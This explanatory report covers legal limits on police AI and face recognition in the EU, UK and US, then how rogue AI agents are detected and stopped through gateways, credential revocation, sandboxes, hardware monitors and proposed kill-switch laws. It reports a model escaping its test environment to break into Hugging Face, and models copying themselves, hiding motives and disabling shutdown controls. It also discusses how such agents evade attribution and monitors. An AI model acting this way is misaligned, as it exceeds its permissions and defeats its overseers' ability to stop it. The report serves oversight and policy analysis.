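Few laws require a police force to show that its reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes. Most legal limits instead reserve certain decisions for people. A machine's output can lead to four such decisions, and the people who may make them differ between the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States:

| Decision | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
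| Naming a suspect | Software may, with strict limits on live cameras | Software may, under police policies | Software may, unless a state or city restricts it |
| Stopping someone | An officer | An officer | An officer |
| Issuing an arrest warrant | A judge or, in some countries, a prosecutor | A magistrate or judge | A judge, magistrate or, in some places, a court clerk |
| Holding a criminal suspect beyond the first few days | A judge | A magistrate or judge | A judge or magistrate |

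### Naming a suspect in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others that it classes as high-risk. The bans are in Article 5 and have applied since 2 February 2025.

The EU AI Act bars police from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on a profile of the person or on personality traits (WilmerHale, *Prohibited AI Practices*, 2024). AI may still support a human assessment of someone's part in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. For example, police could not use a program that rated a man dangerous because of his debts and his address, but they could use one to help assess him after his fingerprints turned up on a stolen safe. A bail score that uses past convictions probably falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems instead.

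Article 5 also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in 16 listed kinds of crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Burglary and shoplifting are not on the list. An EU force could not copy Western Australia's watchlist, which included registered sex offenders.

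Even under an exception, police may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of a person they are already targeting. They must first assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and get permission from a judge or an independent authority, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. In an emergency they can start without permission but must ask for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from these police rules.

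The Act is more lenient about searches of stored images. Article 26 requires police to get permission within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect or convicted person. It exempts searches that first identify a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. Identifying a stranger in security footage is normally that kind of search, and it led American police to arrest Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson. Article 26 would still have helped the two men, because it forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match.

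Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two trained people to verify a face match separately before anyone acts on it. Police, immigration and border agencies are exempt wherever this check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, even though they can detain someone over a false match.

Neither article applies yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties for law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply. The Omnibus did not weaken rules already in force, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out, so the limits on live cameras still apply. Until December 2027, however, the AI Act does little to restrict retrospective searches, which have caused all the best-documented wrongful arrests. Those searches come under the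 Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 data protection law that allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

### Bridges, Thompson and the planned British law

Britain has no statute on police face recognition. The police rely on their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, and judges have held that this is enough for photographs, watchlists and live cameras. Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that taking fingerprints or DNA requires a specific statute because it is physically intrusive.

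Ed Bridges brought the first major challenge to live facial recognition, after South Wales Police used it near him in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because the force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not find the use of the cameras disproportionate, so a force with a tighter policy could still use them.

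Shaun Thompson's case tested such a policy. On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* that his passport and bank cards did not convince them. The force later agreed to pay him a settlement. By then it had rewritten its policy, and he and Silkie Carlo, who runs Big Brother Watch, challenged the new version.

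The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The new policy allows cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, at protective security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. The claimants argued that officers could call almost any busy area a hotspot because the policy let them draw on "operational experience". The judges took this to mean the force's collective experience, used alongside crime data. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes the chain of command as "a far cry" from one officer's hunch.

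The claimants did not argue that the cameras were disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duties, so the court did not decide either question. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, south London. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal.

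On 4 November 2026 the government promised a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will be able to use it only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". Bridges's lawyers had asked the courts to require reasonable suspicion or a real probability that a wanted person would be there, but the courts held this was unnecessary. The government's test is weaker than the one the lawyers proposed, since a wanted person could be almost anywhere in a large city.

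Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that ministers plan to create a framework for the technology through the Police Reform Bill. A new watchdog will be able to ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition if the force breaks the rules. William Webster, who currently oversees police biometrics, wants to know what will go into the statute and what into a code of practice, and whether the watchdog will have enough money, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. Big Brother Watch objects that codes offer "little legal accountability if breached". Whether that objection is fair will depend on how much of the framework Parliament puts into the Bill itself.

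### Why America has no general statute

The US Constitution leaves most policing to the states, and about 18,000 agencies do the work. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme. Congress could still regulate federal agencies, attach conditions to police grants or regulate companies that sell software across state lines. Members have introduced bills to restrict police face recognition since at least 2019, but Congress has not passed a general law, partly for political reasons.

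In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo to federal agencies, M-25-21, with guidance on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their effects, train the people who operate them and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memo does not bind state or local police.

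Some states have set some limits on police use of facial recognition. In Washington, police need a warrant, an emergency or, for missing people, a separate court order before they identify people in real time. Maine bans most government use, and its police need probable cause to believe that the person in an image committed a serious crime before they can request a search. Maryland and Washington both forbid police to rely on a face match alone for probable cause, and Maryland also requires independently obtained evidence. A Maryland court could still have to decide whether a line-up built around the match counts as independent. Under Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, such a line-up is not enough to support a warrant.

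### Can an alert justify a stop?

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. EU or national law can authorise exceptions, provided that the person can at least obtain human intervention. The AI Act is stricter about live face recognition, because its ban on adverse decisions based solely on a match has no such exception.

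Article 11 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an officer who glances at an alert and then stops the person has technically made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar rule in general data protection law, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If courts read Article 11 the same way, a match that officers routinely follow could count as an automated decision and fall under Article 11, even though an officer makes the stop. The court has not yet applied this reasoning to police alerts.

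Under British law, an arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion and cannot rely on a superior's order alone, as the House of Lords held in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996). But those grounds can come from a computer. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), the Police National Computer wrongly indicated that someone in a car might be armed, and the Court of Appeal held that the entry gave officers reasonable grounds for an arrest. The court added that an entry may not be enough where the circumstances call for further enquiries.

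The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions by British police. Previously, police could take a significant decision by automated means alone only if a law required or authorised it. Since February 2026 they have generally been able to do so if they tell the person affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Police can withhold those safeguards to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The old restriction still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. A force could therefore automate a significant decision based on number plates more easily than one based on faces. The law still gives the power of arrest only to people.

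These rules do not apply to a decision that had "meaningful human involvement", and Alvi Choudhury's arrest shows how hard that may be to judge. Police arrested Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, in January 2026 and held him for nearly ten hours after a retrospective search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment, but also told him in writing that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. If comparing two similar faces counts as meaningful involvement, the law's protection against automated decisions would rarely apply to face matches.

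American courts have also accepted database records as grounds for a stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy ran a truck's plate and learned that its owner's licence had been revoked. The Supreme Court allowed him to stop the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving, though it said this would not hold if he saw, for instance, that the driver was much younger than the owner. A correct plate read can therefore justify a stop before anyone has looked at the driver, at least when the record points to an offence.

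Prosecutors can sometimes use evidence that police found because of a mistaken record. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man and found drugs and a gun because a neighbouring county's database listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn five months earlier. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use both, because the error was isolated negligence rather than deliberate or systematic misconduct. A police force that knew its software often gave false alerts would have more trouble arguing that an error was isolated.

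### Could a machine issue a warrant?

The US Supreme Court came closest to this question in *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972). Tampa allowed clerks of its municipal court to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. A man arrested on one of these warrants argued that only a judge or a lawyer could issue it. The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and detached, and able to determine whether there is probable cause. The clerks met both requirements because they worked for the court, had no connection with the police and dealt with simple offences such as drunkenness and trespass.

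Neutrality would depend on who built and controlled the program. The Court held in *Connally v. Georgia* (1977) that a justice of the peace was not neutral because he earned $5 for each warrant he issued and nothing for each one he refused. A company that charged for each warrant its program issued would have the same incentive. A program whose settings the police could change would not be neutral either, because the police would control the decision on their own applications.

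A language model's ability to judge probable cause is harder to assess. It can read an affidavit, compare it with past cases and identify what is missing, all without fatigue. It could prompt every applicant to say whether a suspect's name came from face recognition, which nobody seems to have asked the detectives in the Osorio and Cleveland cases. But there is no set of correct answers to check its decisions against. Finding drugs does not show that there was probable cause beforehand, and most of the available examples are applications that judges approved, perhaps too readily. An officer could also reword a refused application until the program accepted it, unless the court limited resubmissions.

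*Shadwick* also left open whether a state could give the power to issue warrants to someone entirely outside the judicial branch, noting that the clerks in that case worked under a judge's supervision. The Court assumed throughout that a person would hold this power. A program that a court owned, tested and supervised would have a stronger claim to it than one run by the police, but no court has ruled on either. The federal rules of criminal procedure currently assign warrants to judges, so the constitutional question would arise only if a legislature or court changed rules like these. The Osorio ruling, that a detective may not delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI, concerned the person applying for a warrant rather than the one issuing it.

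In England and Wales, magistrates issue most arrest and search warrants under statutes that refer to a justice of the peace. In the EU the rules vary by country, but a European arrest warrant must come from a judicial authority. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that German public prosecutors did not qualify, because ministers could give them instructions in individual cases. A program under an interior ministry's control would face the same objection. The AI Act's preamble, which is not binding by itself, says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "human-driven".

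### Bringing a prisoner before a judge

Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to bring anyone held on a criminal charge promptly before a judge or another officer with judicial power. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2014 that 48 hours is ordinarily enough and that any longer delay must be absolutely exceptional. It also said the detainee must appear in person, partly so that the judge can ask how the police have treated him.

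The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule, which binds Britain and every EU country. In *Brogan v United Kingdom* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights found that four days and six hours without seeing a judge was too long. Under its judgment in *Schiesser v Switzerland* (1979), the official who holds the hearing must be independent of the government and the parties, hear the detainee personally, review the reasons for detention and be able to order release. A legislature could give software the power to release people. It is much harder to see how software could personally hear someone in the sense the court meant, and the court has never accepted a machine as a judicial officer.

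These rules would make fully automated detention on a criminal charge unlawful after the first few days at most. They only partly cover the time before the hearing with a judge. For example, a locked door that opened only for people a camera had cleared could hold someone for hours before any judge heard of it. The detention would still need a lawful ground, and British law also requires a custody officer to decide whether to hold an arrested person at the police station.

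The American version is weaker. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court required a judicial finding of probable cause for anyone held after an arrest without a warrant, and a 1991 decision set a normal limit of 48 hours. The judge can decide on paper, without seeing the prisoner. People arrested on a warrant, as Dillon, Richardson and Angela Lipps all were, do not get this review because a judge has already found probable cause. If the warrant rests on a false match, a chance to discover the error is lost. The United States has ratified the Covenant, but declared that US courts cannot enforce it directly.

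The rule on prompt hearings also covers only criminal charges. Other detainees, including those held for deportation, have a right under the Covenant to challenge their detention in court, but they must bring the case themselves. M-J-M-A- had a lawyer to do this, but when a tool like the one ICE used in New York recommends detention, someone without a lawyer may remain in custody without any judge having examined the recommendation.

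American law allows a risk score to influence a judge's decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS scores, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and that the judge received written warnings about its limits. An appeals court reading a judge's reasons cannot easily tell how much a score influenced them.

### When the supplier says no

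Some AI companies restrict police more tightly than American law does. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition service in June 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. In 2024, Microsoft barred US police departments from using its version of OpenAI's models for face recognition. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids live biometric identification in public for law enforcement and crime predictions based solely on profiling. Both of OpenAI's bans resemble those in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but they have fewer exceptions and also apply outside Europe.

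Anthropic's usage policy bans predictive policing and tracking people without their consent. In September 2025, the news outlet Semafor reported that the company had refused requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies, and that the refusals had annoyed White House officials. A larger dispute followed with the Defense Department, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

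On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither order decided whether the government must accept a supplier's limits. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Defense Department and soon added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

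The government argues that elected officials and courts should decide what is lawful, and that a supplier should not have a veto over public agencies. This is reasonable where the law sets clear limits. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model can combine them into detailed profiles of a whole population. Courts also disagree over plate-reader searches, which supports Anthropic's claim that the law is behind.

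In late 2026, these bans were still part of terms of service or individual contracts. A company can relax them under pressure, and a police force that dislikes them can buy from Clearview AI instead.

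## How AI systems find and stop other AI systems

An AI company that forbids police from using its model for face recognition can enforce the ban by closing the customer's account. It can stop a misbehaving AI agent the same way, if it knows which account the agent is using. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had left its test environment and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers reported agents reaching systems they had no permission to enter. By the end of September, members of Congress had introduced bills on stopping such agents, and the chip company NVIDIA had released tools to stop them.

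Much of this work needs no AI, since ordinary software can block a password or halt a program. AI is most useful as a monitor that watches agents and raises an alert or blocks an action, because an agent can do a great deal before a person reads the first alert. According to SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents*, experts suggest that external "Guardian agents" could watch and contain an AI system that goes wrong.

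### From an unusual download to a deleted program

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to collect unpaid bills, and one night the agent starts copying medical records. All the hospital's agents send their requests through a gateway, which logs them. The billing agent's account normally opens about 200 records an hour, but tonight it opens 6,000. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends using such a gateway to detect sudden jumps in requests, unusually large downloads and repeated permission denials. These signs are only leads, since an end-of-year audit could cause the same jump.

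The hospital must then establish whether an agent is responsible. The gateway's log shows which credential (a password, key or token) came with each request. The hospital's computers separately log which program was using that credential at the time. That program might be the billing agent, an employee's script or a thief's software.

Finding the agent's owner can take longer because several companies may be involved. The hospital runs the agent, but a billing firm may have built it on an AI developer's model. The hospital can shut the agent out of its records, the billing firm can withdraw the program, and the developer can cut off the agent's access to the model.

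The hospital may restrict the agent before finding its owner. At 6,000 records an hour, the agent would affect another 3,000 during a half-hour search for the right person at the billing firm. The hospital therefore quarantines the agent immediately, isolating it without deleting anything.

Investigators then preserve evidence, including the logs, the agent's instructions and its exchanges with the model. They also copy the program's working memory, which disappears if someone switches off the computer. This evidence may show whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed an employee, or followed instructions that an outsider hid in a document it read.

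If an employee ordered an audit, the hospital can release the agent. If an outsider planted the instructions, the hospital can fix the weakness and restart the agent with new credentials. If the hospital deletes the agent, it must also find any copies and replace every password the agent could have read.

### Why attribution is hard

An agent usually consists of a model and a much smaller program that sends requests to the model and acts on its answers. A large model needs expensive chips, but the program may run on an ordinary computer, and many copies of it can use one model. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the controls that shut them down. If an agent has left five copies on other machines and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all five is 59 per cent. Copies that use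 the same credential also look alike in the gateway's log.

Shared credentials cause a similar problem when the agents are unrelated. If 30 agents use one key, the log shows that one of them opened the records but not which one, and revoking the key stops all 30. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises firms to list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's workload its own identity. Sherlock adds that this identity should be separate from that of the person who launched the agent.

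That advice works only for agents the organisation knows about, because an unregistered agent has no entry to look up. Employees can start agents themselves, and others come with software the organisation buys. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) claims that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems.

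An agent can also give a false name, since the name a program sends to a website is just text. *Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026) describes Foushee's proposed crackdown on web crawlers that conceal their identity. Foushee's office says bots make up more than half of web traffic, so being automated is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

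An AI agent can identify itself by signing each request with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature against a public record. The signature is hard to fake, but anyone who steals the key can sign with it too. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), US Representative Josh Gottheimer says his bill would put "a driver's license on every AI agent". A signature is more like a number plate, which identifies a car's registered owner but not who was driving.

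### Four ways to stop an agent

The best method depends on how much the operator knows and controls. The speeds below are rough and assume that the operator has prepared in advance:

| Method | Speed | Can the operator undo it? | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Seconds, though some services accept a credential until it expires | Yes, by issuing new ones | Stops everything that shares the credential |
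| Quarantine | Seconds to minutes | Yes, and the records survive | Interrupts services that rely on the agent |
| Suspending the process | Almost immediate | Yes, and the program usually resumes where it stopped | Small, unless other programs are waiting for it |
| Cutting off computing power | Seconds to minutes | Only partly, because unsaved work and evidence in memory disappear | Stops every job on the same machines |

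Suspending the process does the least damage, but the operator must know which process to suspend and control the computer it runs on. Any copies also keep running. Revoking a credential works against every copy that uses it, wherever the copy runs, but an agent with a second credential can switch to it. If the copies all depend on one company's model, that company can stop them all by refusing their requests, though it may have to cut off innocent customers if it can't distinguish their requests from those of the copies.

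Credentials that expire limit the damage when nobody notices a problem. If a hospital's AI agent starts wrongly copying 100 records a minute, a one-hour credential will expire after 30 minutes on average, by which time the agent will have copied 3,000 records. Shortening the credential to ten minutes reduces the average to five minutes and 500 records. This works only if the system checks the agent again before renewing the credential, and a fault in the renewal system could stop every agent in the hospital.

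Slowing an agent down is another option. If the gateway allowed the hospital's agent one record a minute instead of 100, and a reviewer needed ten minutes to check the alert, the hospital would lose 10 records rather than 1,000. An agent doing legitimate work would still finish, but later. For this reason SC Media's experts favour layers of containment that start with limiting an agent's speed and go as far as dividing up the network.

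A single switch to shut down all AI is much less realistic. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that it is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and block outside ones. Even a local shutdown can cause harm if a hospital or power company relies on the agent. A company also needs to decide in advance whether its own staff or the software's supplier may order a shutdown.

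### NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sentry

An AI agent may be able to interfere with a monitor that runs on the same computer. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026, addresses this by putting one set of controls around the agent and another on separate hardware.

OpenShell, the software layer, runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to the rest of the computer. The organisation using the agent writes rules about which files, networks and programs it may access. If the billing agent tried to open a medical file outside its permitted folder, OpenShell would block it. The software is open-source, so other companies can inspect and adapt it to chips that NVIDIA doesn't make.

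Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a computer's network traffic. In one of NVIDIA's system designs, the processor sits on the computer's only path to the AI model (NVIDIA, 2026), so Sentry can see an agent's exchanges with the model even if someone has tampered with the software on the main computer. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary.

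Sentry gets much of its power from its position on that path, because an agent uses the model to choose each step. Without the model, the agent can't plan a new step, but an ordinary program it has already started, such as a file transfer, may continue until something else stops it.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry acts within milliseconds. A system can block an action that breaks a rule that quickly, but it may take far longer to recognise that a series of permitted actions amounts to theft, and the rules may not cover this at all. Sentry also requires supported hardware, so it cannot follow a copy of the agent to a computer elsewhere.

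NVIDIA sells that hardware, and it presented the platform as a reason to speed up safety research during a debate about whether AI development should slow down. Its technical argument doesn't depend on its motives. The company compares agents to web pages, which became safer once browsers isolated them instead of trusting their code. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because people give agents passwords and permission to act for them, and a sandbox can't prevent an agent from misusing that access.

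### Someone else's computer

So far, everything has happened on the hospital's own systems or those of its suppliers. If the stolen records went to another company's server, the hospital may block traffic to that server, keep its own logs and report what happened. But it may not break into the server to delete the records or stop a copy of the agent.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law from 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The law also bans intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands without permission, with up to ten years in prison for a first offence. It exempts authorised police and intelligence work but not victims who strike back. Members of Congress proposed a limited exception for victims in 2017 and 2019, but neither proposal passed.

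Under this law, a company that sends an AI agent into someone else's network to pursue an intruder has the same legal problem as one that sends an employee. But an agent ordered to guard its owner's network might follow an intruder out of it on its own initiative. Prosecutors might then struggle to convict anyone, even if the agent did serious damage, because the crime requires a person who acted knowingly or intentionally.

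The lawful route is to ask whoever controls the other computer. The hospital can ask the company that hosts the server to suspend the customer's account, and ask the AI developer to cut off the model. Both would be acting on their own systems. But a host in another country may take days to reply, or never reply.

A 2003 incident shows what can go wrong when software pursues other software without permission. On 11 August, a self-copying program, or worm, called Blaster began to spread between computers through a flaw in Windows. A week later, another worm, Welchia, entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer. Its unknown author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

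Welchia caused a lot of disruption while doing what looks like a public service. To find its next computer, it sent short messages to huge numbers of addresses and waited for replies. If 2,000 infected computers on one network each sent 100 messages a second, the network would carry 200,000 a second on top of its normal traffic. These messages clogged the US Navy and Marine Corps network, and in September the State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours after Welchia got in. The computers' owners hadn't agreed to the repair or the restart, and they had nobody to call when the repair failed.

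Welchia followed fixed instructions. A modern AI agent could choose its targets more carefully, which would reduce network traffic, but it could also make new kinds of mistakes. It would still be changing computers without their owners' consent.

### How the FBI deletes code from private computers

Welchia's author had no right to remove malicious software from other people's computers, but the FBI has done so with a court's permission. In early 2021 hackers broke into computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software and left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder return. Many owners removed them, but hundreds of American computers still had them in April, when a federal court in Houston authorised the FBI to delete them. The FBI deleted each web shell by sending a command through it. It did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or remove any other malicious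 software, and it tried to inform the owners afterwards.

In January 2025 the Justice Department announced a larger operation against PlugX, which it said hackers backed by the Chinese government had used to steal information. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to make PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it affected nothing else on the computer. The FBI then removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers under nine warrants, the first from August 2024.

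A 2016 change to the federal rules made these operations easier by letting one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Before that, the FBI might have needed a warrant in each district.

Similar warrants could probably help against an AI agent that someone had deliberately planted on other people's computers. But the rule applies to investigations of computer damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so it is less clear that it would cover an agent that broke in without anyone intending it to. The FBI also knew exactly what it was deleting in 2021 and 2025. An agent may run on common software that the computer's owner uses for other purposes, which makes it harder to describe in a warrant and to remove safely. The PlugX operation also took months, which would be too slow for an agent like the one in the hospital example, which copies 100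 records a minute.

### The two bills

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, followed with the Stop Rogue AI Act. Gottheimer's office dates its introduction to 9 September, although Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) had expected it on the 3rd. The first bill deals with companies that run the largest AI systems, and the second with organisations that have agents on their networks:

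| | AI Kill Switch Act | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies that offer others an AI system whose development took over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before | The standards agency NIST, which would write guidance, and federal agencies and contractors, which would build it into how they buy and use agents |
| What they must be able to do | Stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down | Find, identify and monitor agents, and cut off their access |
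| Who may order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Each organisation, on its own network |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Status in early December 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee | Introduced in the House but not law |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Secretary to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an emergency order. The order must be proportionate to the danger. The company must preserve the model and its activity records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, which officials then check. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but this does not suspend the order, and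 the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding from a monitor, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last category has no minimum level of harm, so an agent that changed a minor safety setting without permission might qualify. The proportionality requirement would then be the main safeguard against an excessive order.

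The bill may also fail to cover the kind of incident that made it famous. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. One could argue, though, that an agent is no longer in a test once it reaches a real company's systems. Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain why the wording doesn't fit it well.

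If each model counts as a separate system, a new model would also escape the $500 million test, because it would have earned nothing in the year before its release. The Secretary could fix this in the annual updates the bill requires to its definitions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to cover because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu argues for the bill by citing hacks by advanced closed-weight models, which run on systems their developers control.

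The government has already stopped AI models without this law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. According to Lieu, officials had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the block as temporary. Opponents of the bill can cite this case to argue that officials already have enough power. Lieu replies that officials had to improvise with a trade rule, which gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would require them to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or returning to an earlier version.

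The Stop Rogue AI Act would be less powerful in an emergency, but it addresses the attribution problem. Its standards would call for a continuous inventory of agents and for proof, not based on the vendor's word, of who built and operates each one. A private company with no federal contracts could ignore them. The act's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet-address services and could gain business from the standards.

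Neither bill was close to becoming law. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no early movement on Kennedy's similar Senate bill or two other AI bills. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Lieu wants a vote before then, but if he doesn't get one, he can reintroduce his bill in January, when Democrats take control of Congress and he joins the House leadership.

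### Whether any agency may pursue agents

Two new federal bodies, the Super Intelligence Force and the Super Intelligence Task Force, have names that suggest a police force for AI. The government had both within weeks of President Trump's 29 September order, which adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI.

The Justice Department announced its Task Force on 5 November. The Task Force coordinates criminal and civil cases and includes the FBI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memo, which concerns misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. The six functions the memo lists do not include tracking down or disabling software.

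Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to advise him on AI strategy. Its head, Jay Clayton, is also Director of National Intelligence. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says Americans want to know that the government is the cop on the beat. But when Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, the government told the company to help those affected repair their systems. Clayton thinks a developer is responsible for what its product does, so officials deal with the company rather than the agent.

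In December 2026, therefore, no American agency had a specific legal power to pursue AI agents. The FBI could investigate a crime involving one and seek a warrant to remove it, as it could with other software. Formal authority to stop an agent at once belonged mostly to the owner of the computer, account or model. The Force's recommendations are due in early February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force is to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches.

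## Who oversees AI systems that pursue AI systems

The owner of a computer or account may have the authority to stop an agent, but agents act so fast that a monitor will often have to make the decision. If the monitor is also an AI model, an attacker can deceive it or take it over, just like the agents it watches. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Law at the Speed of AI* and add that monitoring identifies harm but does not itself prevent it. Adding a second AI may not help, because it may repeat the first one's mistakes.

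### A thousand false alarms

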